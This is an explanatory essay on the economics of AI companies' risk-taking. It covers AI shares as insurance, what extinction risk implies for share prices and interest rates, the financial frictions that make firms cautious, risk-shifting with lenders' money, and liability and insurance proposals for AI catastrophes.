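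Central banks were more worried by late 2026. The Bank of England said that the largest data-centre operators might issue more than $300bn of bonds that year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, 2026). The Bank also warned that AI financing had become so complex, circular and opaque that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) added that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge. If one company's sales depend on another's borrowing, both may fail for the same reason, so owning both does little to reduce an investor's risk.

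### AI shares as insurance

The argument so far depends on AI companies doing well when investors are already doing well. The opposite may be true for people who live mainly on wages. If AI takes their jobs while AI companies' profits soar, shares in those companies pay most when the money is most useful. Investors would accept a lower return on those shares, just as people buy fire insurance even though they lose money on it on average.

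*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents develop it and write most of the paper. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main example, it raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI stocks more than triple, while those from other stocks rise by 20%.

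The table gives the resulting price of each kind of share as a multiple of its annual dividend. In the last two columns, a fifth of singularities cause human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
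| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The effect on a company's choices could be large. Suppose the 10% chance of $12bn pays out only if AI cuts the household's consumption by 25%. With the risk aversion in Chen's example, an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to the household as otherwise. Ignoring interest, the household values the gamble at about $3.1bn, although its expected value is $1.2bn. If the gamble instead pays out only when AI makes the household 50% richer, an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much as otherwise, and the gamble is worth about $0.26bn. A company that followed its share price would look reckless in the first case and extremely cautious in the second, even though its owners' preferences hadn't changed.

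Some evidence suggests that investors pay for this kind of insurance. In *Automation and the Displacement of Labor by Capital*, Knesl finds that companies harmed by technology shocks earn on average 4% a year more than others. This is consistent with investors wanting compensation for holding shares that fall when investors' own jobs are at risk. However, the insurance is incomplete because outsiders cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet. Similarly, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013) note in *Winners and Losers* that innovators cannot sell claims on the profits from their future ideas. In Chen's model, the extra value of AI shares would largely disappear if households could buy the restricted stakes.

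Chen's main example leaves out the chance that AI disappoints. The economy either grows steadily or has a singularity, so AI shares never collapse and pull down the rest of the market. A model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives a very different result. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the extra return that investors demand from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Discounted at 20% a year, a typical share's expected payoff in five years is worth about 60% less today.

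The insurance argument is therefore strongest for someone who owns few AI shares and whose salary is threatened by AI. It is much weaker for someone with half her savings in AI companies through an index fund, because she would lose more in an AI slump than she would need her shares to make up for in a boom. The insurance effect seems unlikely to cancel the ordinary systematic risk currently, but nobody has compared the size of the two.

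### Catastrophe and share prices

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect on any investment, so this danger has little effect on the price of AI shares relative to other assets. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that the relative price of two assets that pay out at the same time depends only on what investors expect in cases where somebody still values money.

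Suppose a bond will pay $1 in ten years and a share in an AI company will pay $3. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance of extinction before then, both assets lose 20% of their value today, and the share is still worth three bonds. An investor who sold the share and bought bonds would gain no protection. A high share price is therefore compatible with almost any belief about the danger.

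Extinction risk can still affect relative prices if it changes what investors expect when they survive. In Chen's table, it lowers the price of AI shares more than that of other shares because it replaces some of the singularities in which AI shares would have paid most. After a disaster that people survive, by contrast, investors would be poorer and would still need money, so they should pay less for shares that it would wipe out.

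In September 2026, after people at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might escape control and destroy humanity, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reported little concern among investors. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the question of whether a company might end civilisation didn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. The danger might even help sales, since governments and companies would have to spend on AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an operational failure like CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out much of that company's market value.

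These comments do not show that the analysts thought extinction was impossible. Even an investor who took the warnings seriously would have no financial reason to prefer other shares. A share price can reflect Malek's worry, because shareholders would survive the failure and bear the loss.

### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates might be more informative because they compare money today with money in the future. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that both very good and very bad expectations about AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In a simple version,

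real interest rate ≈ impatience + γg + h,

where γ measures risk aversion, g is expected growth in consumption and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk raises it by about one. Uncertainty about future income works in the other direction, because people save more as a precaution.

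In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Andrews and Farboodi tested how bond markets respond to news about AI, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or a fall of about 0.1 points in the yearly chance of an extreme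 outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance).

It would be odd for impressive new models to make investors expect less growth, and there are other explanations. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, argues in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3tn to the value of US government debt. In Maresca's 2026 model, the riskless rate falls to near zero even though growth accelerates. In his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise well before any breakthrough as households compete to build up wealth.

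The bond evidence suggests that investors take AI seriously, but it doesn't show whether they expect prosperity or disaster. It therefore can't provide the estimate of danger that share prices lack.

### Owners of the whole market

An investor who owns shares in every company has a financial reason to restrain a dangerous one. BestBrokers' figures imply that the S&P 500 was worth about $68tn in July 2026. Suppose one company in it is worth $1tn and could raise its value to $1.5tn by developing AI faster, but doing so would increase the chance of a catastrophe that would make every company worthless.

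A risk-neutral investor whose only asset is that company gains on average as long as the added chance is below 33%. A risk-neutral investor who owns the whole index gains on average only if it is below about 0.7%, because she would be risking $68tn to gain $0.5tn. If the company's gain came entirely at its rivals' expense, she would gain nothing and should oppose any added risk. These calculations count only money, and she has a further reason to object because her own life would also be at risk.

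The company would get no such warning from its share price. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the added danger lowers the value of all shares by the same proportion, so the company's price still rises by 50% relative to the rest of the market. The owner of the index would have to influence the company through votes or persuasion, and selling her shares in it would leave her exposed to the same catastrophe.

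She has little power to do this. She holds a small part of each company, has no vote in those that remain private, and may face founders whose shares carry extra votes. She would also bear the whole cost of a campaign while sharing the benefit with everyone else. For someone with $1m in the index, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $1,000 in expected wealth, which would not cover much legal work. A large fund manager that votes on behalf of millions of savers is better placed, but restraining one company would achieve little if its rivals took over the same work. The manager would have to press all of them, including any whose shares it cannot buy.

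Owners might also want government to stop AI development. Chen considers a household that can bring this about at a cost. In one example, stopping AI costs 1% of consumption forever, and a singularity that benefits the household is more than twice as likely as one that harms it. The household still chooses to stop AI, because it is very risk-averse and cannot insure itself against the bad outcome. If it could buy the founders' restricted shares, it would let development continue. The example applies to lost income but not to extinction, because in Chen's calculation extinction counts as better than being alive at any level of consumption.

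## Why might a company avoid gambles when its owners do not mind risk?

A company whose owners do not mind risk may still refuse a gamble if losing would do harm beyond the money at stake. After a large loss, customers and staff may leave, and the company may have to drop good projects because it can't raise money cheaply. A company with uneven profits may also pay more tax over the years than one with steadier profits. Rasmusen (2020), in *Why Firms Reduce Business Risk Revisited*, lists these problems among the standard explanations for corporate caution, along with managers' concern for their own pay. He adds that noisy results make it harder to tell when to abandon a project.

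### Losing staff and customers before bankruptcy

Distress costs are the value destroyed when a company is in or near bankruptcy, beyond the loss that brought it there. Direct costs, such as lawyers' fees, are at most a few percent of a company's value, according to *A Market Based Study of the Cost of Default*. Indirect costs are harder to measure but may be much larger, because people start protecting themselves before the company misses a payment.

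*Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) matched Swedish employment records with men's scores on compulsory military enlistment tests. As a company approached bankruptcy, the workers with the highest scores were 65% more likely to leave than the average worker. Most of these departures don't seem to have been dismissals. Swedish companies with more than ten employees must lay off their newest staff first, and talented workers often left before their turn would have come. Debt also had an effect separate from that of poor business. When exchange rates moved sharply against Swedish exporters, talented workers left only the exporters with heavy debts.

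Customers also leave companies in financial distress. In *Indirect Costs of Financial Distress*, Custódio, Ferreira and Garcia-Appendini (2023) compared what the same customer bought from different suppliers after local property prices fell. Purchases from distressed suppliers dropped by an additional 13%, and the effect was stronger where customers could switch suppliers easily. An AI company depends on a few skilled researchers and, in Anthropic's case, on many customers who can leave at little or no notice, so distress could lead it to lose both.

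A risk-neutral company counts the costs of financial distress as part of a gamble's expected value. If distress would destroy 15% of a $30bn company's value, or $4.5bn, a gamble that raises the chance of distress by 10 percentage points has to earn an extra $450m on average to be worth taking.

### Why variable cash flow destroys value

A cash shortage can hurt a company that is not close to bankruptcy. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1992), in *Risk Management*, observe that money from outside investors often costs a company more than money it has earned and kept. They show that this can make a company averse to risk even if its shareholders are not.

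*A Framework for Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) explains why outside money is expensive. Investors can't easily judge what a company is worth, so they suspect that it sells new shares when its managers think the price is too high. The article reports that share prices tended to fall by about 3% when companies issued shares. Borrowing avoids much of this problem, but lenders hold back from a company with large debts because it may use their money to repay older loans. Companies therefore prefer to invest their own cash and often cut investment when they run short. One study the article cites found that companies cut investment by about 35 cents for each dollar of cash flow they lost.

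In the formal model, a company has cash w and invests I, which brings in f(I). Returns diminish, so each further dollar of investment brings in less than the one before. The company raises whatever it lacks, I − w, from outside, at an extra cost C(I − w) that climbs more steeply as it raises more. It chooses I to maximise

f(I) − I − C(I − w).

Let P(w) be the highest value it can reach. Another dollar of cash saves the company from raising its most expensive dollar outside, so P′(w) = C′(I − w). As w grows, the company raises less from outside and the saving shrinks. The rate at which it shrinks is

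P″(w) = f″(I) × dI/dw.

Diminishing returns make f″(I) negative. Because outside money is expensive, a company with more cash invests more, so dI/dw is positive. P″(w) is therefore negative, which means that the value of cash is concave, and losing a dollar lowers the company's value by more than gaining one raises it. Both conditions are necessary. If outside money cost nothing extra, the company would invest the same amount however much cash it had, and dI/dw would be zero.

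Suppose investment brings in 20 times the square root of the amount invested, in millions of dollars, and the company invests all its cash and cannot raise more. With a sure $100m, it earns 20 × √100 = $200m. With an even chance of $50m or $150m, it earns either $141m or $245m, an average of about $193m. The gamble leaves the company's average cash unchanged but lowers its average earnings by almost $7m. The company would do equally well with a sure $93.3m, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

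A company with $150m would do better to invest only $100m and keep the rest, because each extra dollar invested beyond that brings in less than a dollar. This reduces the loss but does not remove it. The table allows for this choice and covers different prices of outside money. Its figures include any unspent cash, minus what the company must repay.

| Cost of outside money | Result with $50m | Result with $150m | Average |
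|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the company's own cash | $150.0m | $250.0m | $200.0m |
| 20% more | $143.3m | $250.0m | $196.7m |
| None available | $141.4m | $250.0m | $195.7m |

If outside money costs no more than the company's own, a company with $50m raises another $50m, invests $100m and loses nothing from the uncertainty.

The harm also depends on whether cash runs short when the company needs it. Froot and colleagues describe an imaginary drug company that wants to spend $200m on research whatever happens to exchange rates, but whose cash flow is equally likely to be $100m, $200m or $300m depending on the dollar. If it pays a bank to fix its cash flow at $200m, it gains $130m of value in the bad case and gives up $100m in the good one, so it gains $10m on average. An oil company has less to gain from such a contract because when the oil price falls, it has less cash but also less reason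 to drill new wells.

AI companies face both kinds of risk. A slump in demand would reduce a company's revenue and its reason to build more capacity, much as a low oil price does for an oil company. A failed research project uses up cash but leaves the company with just as much reason to try the next idea. This friction should discourage risky research more than bets on demand, provided the company can still cut its spending. Froot and colleagues note that a company loses the protection of being able to cut back once it has committed to building, which matters for AI companies with long contracts for computing power.

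### Taxes on uneven profits

Taxes can also penalise variable profits. Suppose a government takes 20% of profits but gives nothing back for losses. A company with a sure profit of $100m keeps $80m. A company with an even chance of a $300m profit or a $100m loss also averages $100m before tax, but it pays $60m in tax half the time, so it keeps only $70m on average. Economists call such a tax convex, meaning it rises more than in proportion to profit.

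Most tax systems are less harsh because they let a company deduct a loss from profits in other years. Albertus, Glover and Levine (2018) say that research has focused on two features, limits on this deduction and rising tax rates. They also describe circumstances in which multinationals' taxes encourage riskier projects.

*Tax incentives to hedge* (Graham and Smith, 1999) found in simulations that taxes were convex on average but concave in about a quarter of cases. For companies that faced convex taxes, making taxable income 5% less volatile cut the expected tax bill by about 5.4%. But *Do Firms Hedge in Response to Tax Incentives?* (Graham and Rogers, 2002) found no evidence that convex taxes lead companies to hedge, though it did find that companies hedge because of the expected costs of financial distress and to borrow more. Taxes are therefore the weakest of these explanations for corporate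 caution.

### How drug companies used a gain in expected cash

The best evidence that financial frictions change research choices comes from the drug industry. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) measured a drug's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of all earlier drugs that had reached human trials. For example, the cholesterol drug Zocor scored low on novelty because it shared 82% of its structure with an earlier drug, Mevacor.

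Novel drugs were a riskier investment but apparently a better one. Drugs that were one standard deviation more novel were 24% less likely to be approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but their patents were worth about 10% more. The patent estimates come from the stock market's reaction when the patent was granted, usually early in development, so they already account for the chance of failure. Diversified shareholders should therefore have wanted more of these drugs.

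Krieger and colleagues then looked for a change that gave some companies more money without improving their research opportunities. In 2003, the United States passed a law creating Medicare Part D, which pays for prescription drugs for older people. Companies that sold to older patients could expect higher profits, but they might also have had more reason to develop new drugs for those patients. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared companies with the same share of sales to older people and the same overall patent protection, but with different drugs still protected.

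Suppose two companies each sell two drugs, one that earns 75% of its revenue from older patients and one that earns 50%. Each company is about to lose its patent on one of the drugs. The company that keeps its patent on the 75% drug gains more from Medicare Part D, although the two companies otherwise look alike.

The study covered 270 companies and about 6,000 drug candidates. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Part D led to 11% more new candidates. Most of the increase came from drugs that shared 30% to 60% of their structure with their closest predecessor, and near-copies did not increase. Companies also developed more drugs for children, for whom Part D had created no new demand, which suggests that they were responding to the money.

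The response began in 2004, two years before the new coverage took effect. Krieger and colleagues infer that these companies had enough cash at the time but feared running short later, so the prospect of higher profits made them bolder. The timing is not conclusive, because a temporary Medicare programme was already paying for some drugs by then. Differences between companies also support their explanation. Listed companies with little cash relative to their assets responded strongly, while those with more cash showed no statistically significant response. However, the difference between the two groups was not always significant.

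Another study of Part D seems to contradict this. In *Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla found little evidence that the extra demand led companies to try scientific approaches that nobody had used before. Different definitions of novelty may explain part of the disagreement, though Krieger and colleagues' own results were similar when they classified drugs by their biological targets. Dranove and colleagues also studied the effect of greater demand, which Krieger and colleagues tried to remove from their comparison. Both findings could be right if greater demand encouraged familiar kinds of drugs and greater financial security encouraged novel ones.

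### Are these costs large enough?

One objection, which Smith raised about distress costs, is that these frictions are too small to explain how cautious companies are.

The usual estimate of distress costs comes from Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*. They studied 31 companies that had taken on very large debts in buyouts and similar deals and later struggled to pay them. Distress cost these companies 10% to 20% of their value. An earlier version of the paper found that the costs arose mainly between the start of distress and the bankruptcy filing, as companies cut investment, sold assets and put off restructuring.

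For a $30bn company, those figures imply that distress would cost $3bn to $6bn. A company with a risk tolerance of $5bn values the earlier 10% chance of $12bn at $0.72bn less than its expected value. For distress costs to explain that whole discount, the gamble would have to raise the chance of distress by 12 to 24 percentage points. Forgoing a sure $1bn would be very unlikely to raise it that much for a healthy company of this size.

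However, the estimate may be too low for companies that depend on talent. Lenders financed the companies in Andrade and Kaplan's study because they expected those companies to cope with heavy debt. Baghai and colleagues found that companies borrow less when they have more talented workers or when their talent is concentrated in a few people. If they borrow less because financial distress would be especially costly for them, a sample of heavily indebted companies will leave out many of the companies that would lose the most from distress.

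Expensive outside finance can make a gamble costly even if the company does not go bankrupt, but this cost is also small for modest gambles. In the square-root example, the company that invests all its cash acts as if its risk tolerance were twice that cash. A gamble with a standard deviation of a tenth of its cash therefore has a risk premium of only about 0.25% of its cash. If the standard deviation is half its cash, the premium is nearly 7%.

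Some corporate caution doesn't fit this theory. *Firms' Foreign Exchange Hedging* (Hommel and Piquard, 2025) examined 1.5 million currency contracts and found that eurozone companies with large cash balances hedge no less than others. Hedging currencies is cheap, while avoiding risk in research can mean giving up the best project, so the finding may not carry over to research. Still, it suggests that cash needs are not the only reason companies avoid risk. The frictions can justify great caution when a gamble is large relative to a company's reserves, but when a rich company turns down small gambles with good odds, its managers' habits or private interests are a more likely explanation.

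### A start-up and a company like Google

These frictions affect a start-up most when it must show results to raise more money. Suppose it can afford one more research project. A modest improvement has an 80% chance of working and would make the company worth $5bn, while a new approach has a 30% chance of working and would make it worth $12bn. If a failed company could still raise money for another attempt, it would be worth $2bn. The modest project then has an expected value of $4.4bn and the new approach $5.0bn, so a risk-neutral company chooses the new approach. If nobody will fund a company after a failure, the expected values fall to $4.0bn and $3.6bn, and the same company chooses the modest project.

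A start-up's main reason to avoid gambles is thus that raising money after bad news is expensive, though it could also lose staff and customers. Having little debt gives only limited protection if the company has promised to buy large amounts of computing power, because it must pay whether or not its research succeeds. Taxes are a smaller reason, since a start-up with no other profits may wait years to deduct a loss and may never deduct it if the company fails.

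Investors' enthusiasm can make outside money cheap for a while. A start-up that raises more than it needs during a boom can take more risk later. But one that counts on raising money again is vulnerable if investors lose enthusiasm, especially if disappointing demand for AI reduces its own revenue at the same time.

Google can pay for a failed project with money from its other businesses and deduct the loss from their profits. It is also much less likely to lose staff and customers through financial distress. Suppose the square-root curve describes the value of cash to three companies, and each must choose between $1bn for sure and the 10% chance of $12bn. A company with $2bn in cash values the gamble at $0.71bn, one with $10bn values it at $0.99bn, and one with $100bn values it at $1.17bn. Only the richest accepts it, even though all three are risk-neutral about their final profits.

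The same friction can arise inside a company that has plenty of cash. Krieger and colleagues point out that a research manager with a fixed budget may have to ask headquarters for more money if a risky project fails. Headquarters may not know whether the project failed because the idea was bad or because the manager was careless, so the manager may choose a safer project even when the company could easily afford the loss.

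## When do capped losses and the right to stop make gambles attractive?

A risk-neutral owner prefers more variable results when something limits her losses but not her gains. Debt can do this, because lenders absorb whatever the company loses beyond the shareholders' stake. Bankruptcy can do the same after a large accident, because a bankrupt company cannot fully compensate its victims. The right to stop a failing project also limits the owner's losses, but it prevents further losses instead of shifting them to others.

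### Gambling with lenders' money

Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes 80, so its shares are worth 20. It can exchange its assets for a gamble that pays 150 or 30 with equal odds. The gamble is worth 90 on average, so a risk-neutral company without debt would refuse it. But if the gamble pays 150, the shareholders keep 70 after repaying the debt. If it pays 30, the lenders take everything and the shareholders owe nothing. The shareholders' expected payoff therefore rises from 20 to 35. The lenders' expected payoff falls from 80 to 55, so they lose 25 while the shareholders gain 15.

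Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, used this incentive to explain why nobody lends $100m to a company whose founder has invested $10,000. They also described shares as a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. Here, the shareholders can buy the company back from its lenders for 80 when the debt falls due, and they will do so only if it is worth more than that. Robert Merton had shown that such an option becomes more valuable as the value of the assets becomes more variable. In this table, the assets are always worth 100 on average:

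| Possible values of the assets (equal odds) | Shareholders' average | Lenders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 20 | 80 |
| 80 or 120 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 or 150 | 35 | 65 |
| 20 or 180 | 50 | 50 |

The shareholders gain from the spread only when losses could exceed their stake of 20, so a company with little debt has little reason to gamble this way. In the original example, the shareholders would gain from the gamble only if the debt were above 50.

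Lenders who anticipate the gamble will lend only 55 in return for a promise to repay 80. The owner then has 55 in cash and shares worth 35, a total of 90 instead of 100. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owner bears the cost of his own incentive to gamble, which gives him a reason to accept restrictions from lenders or pay for an independent audit. If he cannot commit to keeping the assets safe and must borrow the full 80, lenders will demand a promise to repay 130. Keeping the assets safe would then leave him with nothing, so he has even more reason to gamble.

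### Start-ups that are running out of money

Founders often hear that a start-up should take high-variance bets if it is on course to run out of money, and avoid them if it is on course to become profitable. In a well-known story, FedEx founder Fred Smith took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas after a lender turned him down. He won $27,000 at blackjack, enough to pay a $24,000 fuel bill.

Even at fair odds, he had less than a one-in-five chance of turning $5,000 into $27,000. But $5,000 would not have bought the fuel. If the company's survival was worth $1m, a 15% chance of saving it was worth $150,000, far more than the $5,000 he staked. On those figures the gamble increased the company's total value, so the lenders may have gained too.

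This advice seems to conflict with the earlier example of a start-up that avoided a risky project because it could not raise money after a failure. But that start-up had a safer way to survive, a modest project with an 80% chance of making it worth $5bn. If investors would fund only a breakthrough, the modest project would be worth nothing, and the start-up should choose the risky project, with its 30% chance of $12bn.

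### Do companies near failure take more risk?

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) tested the theory on 184 oil and gas companies. The companies report spending on exploration separately from spending on developing known reserves. Exploration is much riskier. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of development wells.

Companies with more debt explored less, the opposite of what we would expect if shareholders were gambling with lenders' money. The share of investment that went to exploration was 8.5% below its average when a company's debt ratio was one standard deviation higher, and 21.6% lower among the most indebted quarter. Companies also took less risk in the years before they went bankrupt. Because companies choose how much to borrow, Gilje also studied the commodity shocks of 1998 and 2008, which raised debt ratios regardless of managers' plans.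 The companies these shocks affected most cut their risky investment relative to the others.

The cuts were largest at companies with bank loans, debts due soon, and strict covenants (conditions a borrower must meet). The covenants did not mention exploration, but Gilje thinks they gave banks indirect influence over it. His findings are therefore compatible with shareholders wanting to gamble and lenders preventing it.

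*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found a similar pattern among American industrial companies after hurricanes. Moderately distressed companies invested in risky, low-value lines of business. The most distressed did not, because they had broken covenants and their creditors had gained control. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* also reports that companies' operating risk rose after they issued debt, especially if they had low credit ratings. This is weaker evidence, since a company might borrow to fund a risky project it would have wanted anyway.

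An AI start-up that raises most of its money by selling shares has few lenders at whose expense it could gamble. But a promise to buy computing power works much like a debt, because the supplier loses money if the start-up fails. Gilje's results suggest that the supplier could prevent gambling as a bank can only if its contract gave it some influence over the start-up's decisions.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

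Accident victims are in a similar position to lenders, but they never agreed to the risk and could not charge for it. Suppose a company with assets of 100 has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000 to other people. The expected harm is 10, but the company's expected loss is only 1, because it can pay at most 100 even if a court holds it liable for the full 1,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

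A cap on losses makes rare, very large accidents cheaper for a company than frequent small ones with the same expected harm. If a company can pay at most 100, a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 and a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000 both have an expected harm of 10, but the company expects to pay 10 for the first and only 1 for the second.

In Shavell's model, a company can reduce the probability of an accident, p(x), by making an effort that costs x. The best level of effort for society minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the harm. A risk-neutral company with assets of y, less than L, instead minimises

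x + p(x)y.

Suppose p(x) is 0.01 × exp(−x), so each unit of effort cuts the chance of an accident by 63%. With L = 1,000, the best level of effort for society is 2.3, which cuts the chance from 1% to 0.1%. A company with assets of 500 chooses an effort level of 1.6, and one with assets of 100 makes no effort at all.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires an effort of 2.3, any company with assets above about 370 will comply, because complying removes its liability. Under strict liability, a company of that size would make an effort of only 1.3. The negligence rule works better here, but only because the court knows how much care is appropriate.

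A risk-neutral company also wouldn't choose to insure against the whole harm, because the insurance would cost at least 10 and save it only 1. Legislators would have to make it compulsory. A risk-averse company might be more careful. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that some risk-averse parties with too few assets to pay for the full harm take more care than some who could pay.

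In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, considered whether AI companies could pay $20bn in damages, roughly what insurers could cover. He thought that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon certainly could, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors were willing to provide more money. His figures date from July 2025, and Anthropic at least has grown a lot since. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash, so he concluded that limited assets were not the industry's main problem. He thought competition and overconfidence mattered at least as much.

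A catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. US regulators value a life at about $10m, so a million deaths would amount to about $10tn. Much smaller losses can exceed what a small company could pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that a start-up can offer automated legal help to thousands of users at low cost, so a systematic error might cause far more damage than the start-up could pay for.

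### Charging companies for near misses

To make AI companies pay for risks of this size, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as they do to blasting with dynamite. He thinks negligence law is inadequate because nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient. He also proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, according to the announcement of one of his talks (Harvard College events calendar, 2026).

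Neither measure covers a catastrophe too large to insure, so Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the harm to the victim, after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the company with assets of 100 also has a 10% chance of a near miss that causes harm of 5. In a catastrophe, it would fail to pay for 900 of the 1,000 in harm, which averages 9 at a 1% chance. A court can recover that 9 by adding 90 to the damages for each near miss. The company can afford the total of 95, and its expected cost from the risk of catastrophe rises from 1 to the full 10.

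The method fails if near misses are too rare. If they were only as likely as the catastrophe, a court would have to add 900 to each award, which the company could not pay. Weil acknowledges this, and says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they could cover only ten times that loss. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10bn. At that limit, 1,000 near misses would be enough to cover a catastrophe that killed a million people, and ten would be enough for one that killed 10,000, but neither would be nearly enough for human extinction.

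*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so might be unconstitutional. It also argues that it may be hard to tell which small accidents are related to a possible catastrophe, and that courts' estimates of the danger would vary widely, so companies might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. Weil accepts that current US law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and limits their size relative to ordinary damages.

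Weil argues that juries' estimates can vary as long as they are roughly right on average, because companies respond to the liability they expect. This holds for a risk-neutral company that can pay every award. But suppose juries are equally likely to award punitive damages of 20 or 160, so that the average is the correct 90. After compensating the victims of the near miss, the company has only 95 left, so it pays either 20 or 95, an average of 57.5. Unpredictable awards therefore weaken the incentive even when juries have no bias.

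Trout proposed that the government instead charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would be based on a survey that rewards experts for honest answers. The company would pay before any accident, while it still has money, but the fee would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates.

Other critics doubt that liability should have such a large role. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability would make customers pay, through higher prices, for cover that many victims already have through their own health insurance. The extra cost could outweigh the gain in safety. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) answers three scholars who think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. California has not adopted Weil's approach. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability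 and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the state's 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies to report risks and safeguards but caps financial penalties at $1m.

### The right to abandon a project

The right to stop a project, which economists call a real option, also limits a company's losses, without making anyone else bear the rest. It makes uncertainty valuable, but only if the company can learn whether the project is good in time to stop it. Rasmusen therefore distinguishes value risk, which is uncertainty about a project's average profit, from cash-flow noise, which is variation in its results around that average.

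He illustrates the difference with a company that must choose one of three soaps to sell for up to three years. The company is equally likely to be well or badly suited to selling soap, and it doesn't know which.

- Soap A earns nothing, whatever happens.
- Soap B earns 1 a year if the company is well suited and loses 1 a year if it is not.
- Soap C earns 2 in a normal year, which has a 70% chance. In a difficult year, it loses 1.33 if the company is well suited and 8 if it is not. Its average profit is therefore 1 or −1 a year, the same as for soap B.

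If the company had to sell its soap for all three years, its expected profit would be zero with any of the soaps. With soap B, it knows after a year whether to stop. It earns 3 if it is well suited and loses only 1 if it is not, so its expected profit is 1. With soap C, it learns nothing until a difficult year, and a badly suited company has a 34% chance of never having one. Such a company loses 2.19 on average, so the overall expected profit is 0.405. Soap B is therefore worth more than twice as much as soap C, even though soap C has the most variable results.

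Rasmusen also models a project that earns an average of either π or −π a year, with noise of σ around that average. The company keeps updating its estimate of the chance that the project is good. With an interest rate of r, it should stop when the odds of a good project against a bad one fall to

(k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = √(1 + 2rσ²/π²).

More noise raises k, so the company gives up sooner. Suppose π is 15, r is 12%, and the project is equally likely to be good or bad. The project would be worth nothing on average if the company could never stop, and 62.5 if it could learn immediately whether the project is good. With noise of 10, the project is worth about 55, and the company continues until the chance that it is good falls to about 2%. With noise of 30, it is worth about 36, and the company stops at 14%. A risk-neutral company would therefore pay to reduce the noise, even though it doesn't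 mind variable profits in themselves.

### Small trials before large training runs

AI companies can use the right to stop by testing an idea on a small model before they pay for a large training run. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working, a full run costs $1bn, and success is worth $5bn. A company that goes straight to the full run loses $0.5bn on average. If a $20m trial first reveals whether the idea works, the company pays for the full run only one time in ten and gains $0.38bn on average.

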